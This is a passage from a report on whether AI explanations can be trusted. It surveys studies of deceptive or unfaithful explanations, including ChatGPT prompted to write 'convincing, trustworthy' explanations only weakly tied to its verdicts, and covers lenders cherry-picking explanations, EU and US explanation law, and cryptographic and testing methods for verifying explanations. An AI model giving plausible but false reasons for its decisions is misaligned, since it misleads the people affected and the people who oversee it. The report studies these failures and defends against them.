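Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 study by Langer and others, in which people were more likely to comply with a request that came with a reason, even a trivial one. Their own results suggest that this effect has limits. Some of their deceptive explanations were logically invalid, meaning that the verdict would not follow even if the stated reason were true. Participants believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when these explanations were invalid than when they were valid. For true headlines, invalid reasoning made no significant difference. Careful readers may therefore catch some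 bad arguments, but checking the logic won't reveal that a valid argument starts from a false claim.

### Faithful but unusable, usable but unfaithful

A faithful explanation is little use to someone who can't understand it. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of explanation for software that detects fake product reviews. One highlighted the words that contributed most to a classifier's decision, using a method that traces the network's output back to its input. For the other, the researchers interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews and turned the answers into instructions for ChatGPT, which then classified each review and explained its decision in terms similar to those people had used.

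A group of 166 people saw both kinds of explanation, highlighting and written, for six reviews. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better), the average was 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 1.22 for trust. Many people found the highlighting arbitrary. Real and fake reviews contain much the same words, so readers learn very little from a coloured word.

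But the written explanations had only a weak connection to how ChatGPT reached its verdicts. The instructions called for the kind of reasoning people use, and a second prompt called for a "convincing, trustworthy explanation in simple language". This second explanation was based on the first, without access to the review.

Using people's own beliefs in this way can also reinforce their mistakes. Several of the ten interviewees associated short, plain reviews with real customers, and one admitted to having believed a fake review for that reason. An explanation that appeals to this belief will sound right to anyone who shares it, whether or not it is true of the review or the classifier.

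Naveed and colleagues acknowledge the dilemma and propose that an explanation should both make the system's decision process open to checking and connect the decision to evidence that people can assess. They did not measure how faithful the explanations were or whether people got better at spotting fakes.

Their questionnaire also shows why satisfaction and trust are poor measures of honesty. Satisfaction correlated with understandability at 0.99, and trust correlated with decision support at 0.96, so the answers probably reflected a general liking for one format. People can like an explanation because it is clear or because it leaves out bad news.

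### What short experiments leave open

None of these experiments tested honesty directly. A direct test would use a system whose real reasons the researchers know, give some people those reasons and others a plausible substitute, and check whether people can tell which they were given. Danry's explanations were about headlines, the Delft team wrote its agent's explanations by hand, and Spillner's study produced some explanations by working backwards from suggestions the researchers had chosen in advance. The results make it likely that people would accept a false reason for a loan refusal, but they don't show how often.

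Most participants were also paid volunteers doing short tasks with little at stake. In Delft, for example, the best performers could win a 15-euro voucher. Someone who has been refused a mortgage might read the bank's letter much more carefully. They might also have months to ask questions and compare experiences with other applicants, which no one could do in a half-hour study.

Studies disagree on whether explanations improve decisions. Explanations helped with hotel reviews but not product reviews, and a meta-analysis that Guo and colleagues cite found no significant improvement overall. Some of this disagreement may depend on how much people had to gain and whether the AI was better than they were. The evidence on who is hardest to mislead is also mixed. Experience with AI seemed to help Spillner's participants, while reflective thinking and self-reported knowledge didn't protect Danry's.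 Both results could be right because they concern different traits.

### Some people would rather not know

In all of these experiments, participants were given the explanation. Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, tested whether people would choose to look at one. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes how participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. About 80% of participants looked at the ratings, but only about 45% looked at the explanation when they had the option.

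Some participants earned a larger bonus if the borrower repaid. They were more likely than other participants to look at the ratings but less likely to look at the explanations, especially if they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanation about 10 percentage points more often than people whose pay didn't depend on repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, the difference almost disappeared.

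This suggests that some people avoided finding out that their most profitable choice was also discriminatory. This avoidance explains only part of the result, since more than half of all participants skipped the explanations. But it means a lender can offer its staff faithful explanations and still have loan officers who sincerely say they didn't know race affected a rating.

People may also skip explanations because they don't realise how useful the explanations would be. In a second experiment, which had no conflict over fairness, an AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the applicant had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the applicant had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

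After this, the amount participants would pay for the explanation fell by 25.6%, even though the explanation should have become more valuable. If the gap had caused the high rating, participants now knew that the AI had misread the gap and that they could discount the rating. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan guided them through this reasoning.

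## Does the law require the true reasons?

In the European Union and the United States, the law can require a lender to explain why it refused a loan, and the explanation must give the reasons the lender actually used. But an applicant who suspects the reasons are false has little chance of proving it.

### The right to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers how organisations use personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A lender may still automate loan refusals if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When the lender relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the applicant have a human intervene, give her side and contest the decision.

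Article 15 of the GDPR lets people demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

The case began when a mobile phone company refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her indicated that her credit was very good. Yet the automated assessment had rated her as unable to pay even €10 a month. The Vienna court handling the case saw clear signs that the explanation did not match the facts.

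That court's expert thought that CK should receive the data about her, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data got the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether she had a right to enough information to tell if the decision was really based on what the company told her. It pointed out that without such a right, any company could send false information.

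The Court of Justice ruled that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because she couldn't be expected to follow either. A company can't avoid the duty by using a complicated system. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain how it had reached the real result, which differed from the one it had given her.

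So the European standard requires an explanation to be both true and intelligible, and a plausible substitute for the real procedure doesn't meet it. However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list. It confirmed that CK may check whether her personal data are correct, but gave her no separate right to check that the company had used the procedure it described.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so a lender could still choose a true one that leaves out the most important fact, such as the applicant's sex. The judgment partly protects against this by also requiring that the explanation let the applicant understand which of her data the system used. A lender that used her sex would therefore have to disclose it, but could more easily hide how much difference it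 made.

### When the formula is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it didn't have to tell CK any more because its method was a trade secret. In EU law, a trade secret is information that is not generally known in the trade, has commercial value because it is secret, and has an owner who has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A credit formula could easily qualify. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret.

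The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see.

So someone other than the lender looks at the evidence. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority could also use that evidence to check that the explanation was accurate, but the Court mentioned only the weighing of interests in its answer. However, Article 58 of the GDPR separately lets data protection authorities obtain any information they need for their work, so an authority with enough staff and expertise could make the check. According to Mondaq's *CJEU Issues Judgment on Balancing the Right of Access*, the ruling is likely to raise further questions about when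 and how companies should consult the authorities, and to place an extra burden on the authorities. A later section covers technical ways to prove something about a model without revealing it.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act contains a second right to an explanation (current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include credit assessment.

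Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. The GDPR right covers decisions that a machine makes alone, so Article 86 is most useful when a loan officer decides with the help of a model's rating. But having an employee approve each refusal doesn't necessarily take the lender outside the GDPR. In its 2023 SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

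According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the supplier of a high-risk system must provide instructions that cover the system's limitations, its expected accuracy, and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover how well the system works for particular groups of people. But the supplier owes this information to the organisation that uses the system, such as a bank, not to the bank's customers.

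Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. It did not postpone Article 86, which has applied since August 2026.

Article 86 may have very little effect before December 2027. The EU postponed the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that it doesn't have one yet. The amended Act also generally exempts high-risk systems already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly later. If courts read this exemption literally, a bank could keep its present credit model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. For now, an applicant is much better off relying on the GDPR.

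### Specific reasons in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying only that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough.

The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give reasons that describe factors they actually considered. Lenders can tick a reason on a sample form, but if the real reason isn't listed, they can't just tick the nearest one. They don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" could be enough.

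The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, applied this duty to machine learning in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). Its announcement (CFPB, 2022) confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons even if they relied on complex algorithms. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), a lender might break the law simply by using a model so complex that the lender couldn't tell why the model had refused someone.

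The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to another law firm, Krieg DeVault, the CFPB reasoned that guidance that goes beyond the law is unlawful, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only if necessary to reduce the burden of compliance. The withdrawal didn't change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders still have to give specific and accurate reasons. The regulator no longer warns them that an unexplainable model may itself be illegal, although a court could still reach that conclusion.

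### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) notes that this depends on the state's attorney general finishing the necessary rules in time. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) notes that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could also delay the law.

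The Colorado law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions about consumers. Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains that a company has 30 days after an adverse decision to send the consumer a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The company must also tell the consumer how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of the personal data it used. Consumers can ask the company to correct inaccurate data and have a human review the decision.

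Under these duties, people would learn more about the system than they do from a US credit notice, but less about the reasons for the decision. For example, "Our model rated your application, and we relied on its rating" describes the system's role but doesn't explain why the rating was low.

### One refused loan

Suppose a model estimates an applicant's chance of defaulting at 12%, and the lender refuses anyone above 10%. Her missed payments and existing debts raised the figure most, and her postcode raised it slightly. She is self-employed, and the lender knows the model is less accurate for self-employed people.

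| Law | When it applies | What the lender would have to tell her |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Now, on request, if the decision was automated | Which of her data the model used, including her postcode, and how they led to the refusal. The lender might add that she would have got the loan with €4,000 less debt |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Since August 2026, but possibly with little effect before December 2027 | What part the model played, and the main elements of the decision, such as her debts and missed payments |
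| US credit law | Now | That the principal reasons were her missed payments and existing debts |
| Colorado | From January 2027, if nothing delays it | That it refused the loan, what part the model played, how to get more information, and what rights she has |

The US notice can leave out her postcode because it wasn't a principal reason, but the GDPR explanation, which she has to request, must include it.

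### Consequences, risk and limits

None of these laws fully adopts the 2022 proposal that an explanation should describe expected consequences, attitudes to risk and the limits of the system. The GDPR does require lenders to disclose the "envisaged consequences" of automated decision-making, but this means consequences for the applicant, such as a refusal or a higher interest rate, rather than what the lender expects to happen if it lends her the money.

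She may be able to get that forecast in another way. The Court of Justice noted that CK had a right of access to the credit profile that Dun & Bradstreet created, because data that a company generates about someone are also personal data. By the same reasoning, the applicant could ask for the 12% forecast, but she would still not learn what the lender expected to gain or lose from the loan.

The lender's 10% limit reflects its attitude to risk. No rule specifically requires the lender to disclose this limit, though in Europe it is arguably one of the "principles actually applied". Leaving it out can mislead the applicant. If the lender lowered the limit from 15% to 10% last month, she would have got the loan before the change with the same record. A US notice could still accurately list her missed payments and debts, but she would wrongly assume that her own finances were the only reason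 she was refused.

The law comes closest to the proposal in what it requires suppliers to disclose about a system's limits. Once Article 13 applies, a supplier that knows its model works badly for self-employed people may have to tell the lender. But Article 13 does not require the lender to tell the applicant, who has the most reason to want to know.

### What happens if the reason is false

A lender that gives a false reason breaks the law even if it had good grounds for refusing credit. Under the GDPR, it risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the applicant can sue for compensation. In the United States, the applicant can sue for losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case.

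Colorado's penalties will reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but only the attorney general can enforce the law. Until 2030, companies will get 60 days to correct a violation before facing enforcement, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. A company that gave a false explanation by mistake would therefore usually pay less than one that lied deliberately.

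The AI Act leaves most penalties to the member states. It also provides for fines on companies that give the EU's AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but that office supervises only some systems.

These penalties apply only if someone discovers the falsehood. CK had grounds for suspicion because the explanation contradicted the decision, and whether the two agree is one of the few things a recipient can check. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a poor score and blamed it on a factor that hadn't affected it, she would have had no obvious reason to doubt the explanation.

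### Protection or paperwork?

The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people need explanations in order to use their other rights. Loan applicants can't correct errors in the data a lender used, or tell whether its criteria were discriminatory, unless they know what the data and criteria were. BEUC also expects that having to disclose their criteria will deter companies from using unfair ones. The paper gives no figures on how often explanations lead to successful challenges.

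Some doubt that the duty works in practice. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) reports that scholars see limits to its enforcement, partly because complex models are hard to describe in terms people understand. Bordt and colleagues object that a lender whose interests conflict with the applicant's will choose the explanation that helps her least. BEUC itself warns that Article 86 could become "a purely formal obligation" without clear guidelines. It wants companies to give explanations without being asked, and applicants to be able to complain to a regulator afterwards. Some countries were not ready for such complaints in mid-2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* found that several had yet to appoint the authorities that would supervise certain AI systems.

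CK's experience supports the sceptics. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had to give her more information or properly justify withholding it. The ruling became final, but the company sent nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the company had already done enough. The Court of Justice didn't explain what the company owed her until February 2025, more than five years after the ruling, and few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract.

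But a duty to give true reasons can be useful even if most applicants never challenge them. The lender has to find out why its model refuses people, and might then notice that the model relies on something it shouldn't. The lender also has to make a specific claim that a regulator with access to the model can test. A vague description of the system's role gives the regulator much less to test, so the objection that these duties only produce paperwork applies more strongly to Colorado's law than to the GDPR or US credit law.

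## How can a system be built so that its explanations can be checked?

The Court of Justice confirmed CK's right to an explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually scored her, but gave her no separate right to check that explanation. Engineers can build some of this checking into the system.

### Proving which model produced the explanation

A lender that keeps its model secret can cheat without customers noticing. It can decide with one model and explain with another, use a different model for certain applicants, or switch models after an audit. It can also manipulate the explanation method. LIME, for example, randomly generates cases similar to the applicant's, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The lender could rerun LIME until it happened to produce an explanation that looked innocent.

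*ExpProof* (2025), by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, uses two cryptographic tools to block these tricks. One is a commitment, in which the lender runs its model's weights through a mathematical function and publishes the resulting string of characters. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender can't later produce different weights that match it.

The other tool is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets someone prove that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. A lender could use one to show that the model in the envelope refuses a particular applicant, without opening the envelope. If the statement is false, the lender has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that passes the check.

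The protocol works as follows:

1. Before anyone applies, the lender publishes commitments to its weights and to a secret random number. The model's architecture is public, and the lender either publishes its settings for LIME or commits to them too.
2. An applicant sends her details and a random number of her own. The lender adds the two numbers and uses the total to generate the invented cases. Neither side controls the total, so the lender can't pick convenient cases.
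3. The lender runs the model on her details and on the invented cases, fits the weighted sum, and lists the features with the largest weights.
4. It sends her the decision, the explanation, and a proof that it followed these steps with the committed weights.
5. Her software checks the proof.

Proving every step of the fitting would be slow, so the lender proves only that the result is close to the best possible. A companion calculation gives a lower limit on the error of any set of weights. If the lender's weighted sum has an error of 5.02 and the limit is 5.00, no other weights could reduce the error by more than 0.02.

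Yadav and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets about income and credit, using small neural networks (two layers of 16 units) and 300 invented cases per explanation. Each proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 KB. Generating a proof for a random forest, which combines several decision trees, took about 2 minutes.

When the model gives all the invented cases the same decision, LIME has nothing to explain. A variant avoids this by first finding a nearby case with the opposite decision and explaining the model there. Its proofs took about 5 minutes for the networks and 8.5 minutes for the forests.

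### What the proof leaves open

The proof shows that the lender ran LIME correctly, but not that LIME's approximation is faithful to the model. If LIME picks out the wrong feature, the applicant gets a misleading explanation with a valid proof. A lender could also train a biased model whose LIME explanations don't reveal the bias, and then commit to that model. Yadav and colleagues note that preventing this would require a proof of how the lender trained the model.

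In the earlier example of a bank with illegally obtained data, the proof protects the applicant only if the model takes those data as an input, because they then have to appear among the details that the applicant's software checks. The proof reveals nothing about data that the bank used only to train the model.

Applicants also need to know that they all have the same commitment. A lender that gave each applicant a different commitment could use a different model for each, so it has to publish a single one where everyone can find it. A regulator that tests the committed model then knows that its findings apply to the model the lender uses for all applicants.

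The same tools could prove simpler explanations. To prove theTRUTH of "You would have got the loan with €4,000 less debt", the lender would only need to prove two runs of the model, one on the applicant's real details and one on the altered ones, with no approximation. Yadav and colleagues did not test this, but their system already proves individual runs. The lender could still choose a true counterfactual that hides the real problem, so the applicant should be able to choose the alteration. A woman could then do a paired test on her own case by demanding proof of what the model would have decided if she were a man.

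### When the model is too large to prove

Full proofs are still slow for language models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that takes about 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with up to 13 billion parameters. At that rate, proving a LIME explanation with 300 invented cases would take about 75 hours.

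They propose checking a random sample instead. A neural network is made of layers of units, and each unit calculates its value from units in earlier layers. The provider commits to every value from one run. The verifier then picks an output unit and checks that its value follows from the model's weights and the values of the units that feed into it. It picks one of those units at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the input.

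Checking isolated units doesn't work well. The discrepancies that reveal a substitute model typically appear only in late layers, so a check in an early layer would probably find nothing. A complete path always includes the late layers and ends at an input the provider can't alter.

This reduces the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds, but the guarantee is weaker. Anchuri and colleagues designed the check to detect a substitute model that behaves very differently from the agreed one, so a model that a lender had altered for only a few applicants might pass. Several ways of forging the record failed in tests on image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B, but other forgeries might succeed. The check also reveals some of the model's internal values, so a company might let a regulator run it but not a customer.

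### Testing claims by running the agent

These proofs establish what the provider computed. To find out whether an explanation is faithful, someone has to test its claims, as in the earlier test of whether the car switches to route A when jams become likely. Kim, Mun and colleagues automate such tests in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), for explanations that a language model writes about another system.

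The language model first chooses explanation tools, such as SHAP, and drafts an answer. The researchers' method, called FAX, then splits the draft into separate claims and examines the evidence for each. If a claim depends on an unreliable tool or on the language model's general knowledge, FAX plans up to three tests that could prove it wrong. In each test, FAX alters the situation and runs the agent to see what the agent does. It keeps claims that pass, removes or rewrites those that fail, and omits or qualifies those the tests don't settle.

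Kim and colleagues tested FAX on agents that play Crafter, a game about gathering materials and making tools. A draft explanation might be that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it prioritised gathering iron. FAX can test this claim by removing the iron and running the agent again, and the claim fails if the agent still makes the pickaxe.

The researchers trained one agent to seek diamonds, one to hoard items and one to avoid attacking monsters, so general knowledge of the game wasn't enough to explain what a particular agent would do. In 41 scenarios, a language model read each explanation and derived five predictions about how the agent would behave in altered situations. The researchers then ran the agent to see which predictions were right.

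| Source of the explanation | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Language model without tools | 14% |
| Language model with tools, no verification | 17% |
| The same, after the model reviewed its own draft | 18% |
| Raw output of the explanation tools | 20% |
| FAX | 46% |

The unverified explanations from the language model with tools scored as high as FAX's for informativeness and slightly higher for fluency, so readers would have had no obvious reason to doubt them. Having the model review its own draft hardly helped. On identical drafts, FAX scored 22 percentage points higher than self-review.

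Even so, more than half of the predictions from FAX's explanations were wrong. The scores also depend on what each explanation covers, because an explanation that describes a few simple behaviours may lead to easier predictions. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people understood the agents better. They also did not compare FAX with a system that ran the agent equally often without targeting specific claims, so some of the improvement may come from having more information about the agent.

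A second set of tests used familiar datasets on diabetes, credit and reoffending, where random guessing would score 50%. A language model without any tools scored 74%, against 70% for FAX, apparently because it could guess how the models being explained worked from what it knew about the subjects. When the researchers retrained the reoffending model without the number of prior crimes, the language model without tools scored 54% on that dataset, down from 78%. A good score on familiar data may therefore be weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular model.

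A failed test doesn't always mean that a claim is false. Suppose an applicant has large debts and a history of missed payments, and either would be enough for a refusal. Removing only the debts wouldn't change the decision, so a simple test would wrongly suggest that they didn't matter. Testers need to remove such factors together as well as separately, and to use situations similar to those the agent was trained on.

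The recipient also has to trust whoever runs the tests, because an operator that runs them in private could invent the results. A cryptographic commitment to the agent, with a proof of each run, would prevent this.

### Certificates from a solver

Some systems don't need a separate explanation method because they choose using a solver, a program that searches for the best option that satisfies an explicit list of constraints. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) uses the example of scheduling satellite photographs to show how to turn a solver's refusals into certificates that anyone with the constraints can check.

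When a customer asks why her photograph isn't in the schedule, the program requires the photograph to be included and tries again to build a schedule. If no schedule is possible, it removes the constraints one at a time. If a schedule is still impossible without a constraint, the program discards that constraint permanently. Otherwise, it puts the constraint back. The constraints that remain form the certificate. Together they rule out the photograph, and dropping any one of them would remove the conflict.

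If a schedule could include her photograph, the explanation lists the photographs it would displace and how much value the schedule would lose.

Khan tested this on three satellites, ten requested photographs and one Arctic ground station, in Svalbard. Two of the satellites never pass within reach of the station, so they can't send photographs down. The third has 1.6 GB of free storage, and each photograph takes 1.8 GB. The solver scheduled one photograph, left out two because of trade-offs, and found the other seven impossible. For three of those seven, the certificate listed both the missing connection and the lack of storage.

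For comparison, Khan used a program that explained the refusals by inspecting the finished schedule. It missed the storage problem in all three of those cases. In two others, it listed both the missing connection and the storage problem as causes, although the storage problem alone was enough to block the photograph. A customer who believed this might have paid for access to another ground station and still not gotten the photograph.

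Khan considers the omissions the more serious mistake, but this is doubtful. In those three cases, fixing either problem would have made the photograph possible, so the incomplete explanation still gave a remedy that worked. It left out the other remedy, which might have been easier.

All 15 constraints cited in the certificates passed Khan's checks. Fixing the listed problems made all seven photographs possible, and eight runs with different random settings gave the same explanations. Producing the seven certificates took less than half a second, but a simulated case with 200 requests took 14 minutes. Khan checked correctness on only one small, specially constructed case, without any users.

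A certificate is only as accurate as the constraints behind it. If the solver is given the wrong figure for free storage, the certificate will be logically valid but wrong about the satellite. It also can't cover an option that is missing from the solver's model, such as route C in the earlier example.

One refusal can also have several certificates. For example, a satellite might lack both the storage and the power for a photograph, and either shortage alone would justify refusing the request. The certificate lists only one of them, depending on the order in which the program removes constraints. If the certificate lists storage, a customer who pays for more storage would be refused again for lack of power. A provider should therefore list every certificate, or at least fix the order in advance so that it can't choose the most convenient one.

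Most people also need formal certificates translated into plain language. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026), by Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo of J.P. Morgan, describes a way to do this for certificates about whether financial processes comply with rules. One neural network writes an explanation, a second tries to reconstruct the certificate from it, and a conventional program compares the result with the original. Of 420 explanations, 90.0% passed this check, compared with 76.1% for the best pair of general-purpose language models.

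Some of the failures were false alarms, but the result shows that errors can enter even after a solver produces a perfect certificate. The pass rate measures only whether explanations invent facts, so an explanation can pass while leaving out something important. The second network might also accept wording that a person would misunderstand.

### Models that people can read directly

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin proposes using models simple enough to need no separate explanation. But people disagree about which models qualify. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) propose a test in which someone divides the model into parts, makes a claim about what each part does, and gives evidence for that claim. They must then do the same for each way the parts combine. For example, knowing how a model scores age and blood pressure isn't enough without knowing whether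 it adds or multiplies the scores.

For small formulas, the evidence can be a mathematical proof. If part of a model calculates a positive multiple of (age − 50)², that part's result must be lowest at age 50. Merry and colleagues report that their test works on PREDICT, a model that doctors in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of heart disease. They also stress that a model can pass the test and still be wrong about the world.

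Madsen and colleagues attempt something much larger with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Its last stage scores each possible output by adding up contributions from concepts and a remainder. The model has more than 33,000 named concepts, such as topics and tones, which another AI system labelled throughout the training text. It also learned about three times as many unnamed concepts by itself. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction.

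This makes the last step easy to check, but the earlier layers are still an ordinary network, so the sum doesn't show why a concept became active. In the version trained to follow instructions, concepts account for about 89% of the scores, but that figure includes unnamed concepts. In an early version, roughly a third of the concepts in one test never became active, however strongly the researchers pushed the model towards them. This steering improved after they trained the model specifically to respond to it.

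Madsen and colleagues measured the cost in performance in two ways. They compared Steerling with other models of about the same size on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% |
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0% |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4% |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% |

Steerling averaged about 6 percentage points less than the other models, but they used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability. After training to follow instructions, Steerling scored 33.6% on a different set of benchmarks, about 12 points below the average of five models also trained to follow instructions. All of these models are far weaker than the leading commercial systems of late 2026.

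In the fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues tested smaller models with and without the concept stage, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The concept stage reduced performance slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. But the stage made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models, compared with 4% in Steerling. They acknowledge that this hurt the smallest models' performance and probably makes the design appear to improve faster with scale than it does. They kept the remainder because removing it, which would have forced every prediction through the concepts, reduced performance too much.

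### Six requirements

The first three requirements below come from a 2022 proposal by Krajna and colleagues. The others are based on what these designs can check, and are necessary because an operator can meet the first three with false statements.

| Requirement | Failure it prevents | For the two-route car |
|---|---|---|
| State the expected consequences and the alternatives | Half-truths such as "B usually takes 20 minutes" | B takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 90 otherwise, for an average of 27. A always takes 30 |
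| State the attitude to risk behind the choice | A passenger assumes that "best" means best for her | The car takes the route with the lowest average. The operator chose this rule |
| State what the system didn't search or know | A better option stays hidden, or an estimate passes for a fact | The car compared only A and B. Another route could save at most nine minutes. The 10% chance of a jam comes from 200 trips |
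| Fix the model in advance | The operator explains one model and uses another | The operator publishes a dated commitment to the car's policy, map and settings |
| Allow repeated and comparative queries | A false reason fits the only decision the passenger sees | Anyone can ask what the car would do if jams were more likely, or if the client's shops were on route A |
| Report tested error rates | A sincere or well-written explanation is wrong | In 1,000 altered situations, the stated rule predicted the car's choice 970 times |

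The whole example is invented, including the 200 trips and the 1,000 tests. If 20 of the 200 trips met a jam, the true chance of a jam could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 15%. Route A is faster on average if that chance is above about 14%, so the operator can conclude only that B is probably faster.

The query about the shops could reveal a motive missing from the first three statements. If the operator trained the car to pass a client's shops, moving the shops to route A on a simulated map should make the car change its route.

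The error rate can be misleading, since the stated rule could predict 970 choices correctly just because most of the tests were easy, with jams either very rare or very common. The informative tests are those where the stated rule and a plausible rival rule lead to different routes. Someone other than the operator should choose these tests, and the operator should report the results separately for each kind of trip.

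### Conflicts with secrecy, cost and brevity

Repeated queries conflict most directly with confidentiality. Seven well-chosen queries are enough to find, to within one percentage point, how likely a jam must be before the car switches routes. Zero-knowledge proofs don't prevent this, because they can't hide what the answers reveal. An operator could limit passengers to a few queries about their own trips and give a regulator unlimited access. A commitment reveals nothing about the model, so confidentiality is not a reason to withhold one.

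Proofs and tests also cost money. FAX used about 38,700 tokens (short pieces of text) per question, 2.6 times as many as the same system without verification. But a provider doesn't have to prove every explanation. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a day and each proof takes 1.17 minutes, the average for one of the faster versions of ExpProof. Proving every explanation would take 195 hours of computing a day. If only 1% of those people ask for a proof, the proofs would take about two hours. The lender has to publish the commitment before it decides, but it can generate the proof afterwards.

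Committing to a fixed model is harder if the system keeps learning. A car that updates its policy every night needs a new commitment after each update, and the operator has to keep the old versions in case a passenger disputes an earlier trip. The operator also has to repeat the tests, because an error rate measured on one version may not apply to the next.

Few passengers want to read all six items before a trip. The commitment and the error rates can go on a public page, since they are the same for everyone. The consequences, the rule and the main limit belong in the answer itself, in a few short sentences.
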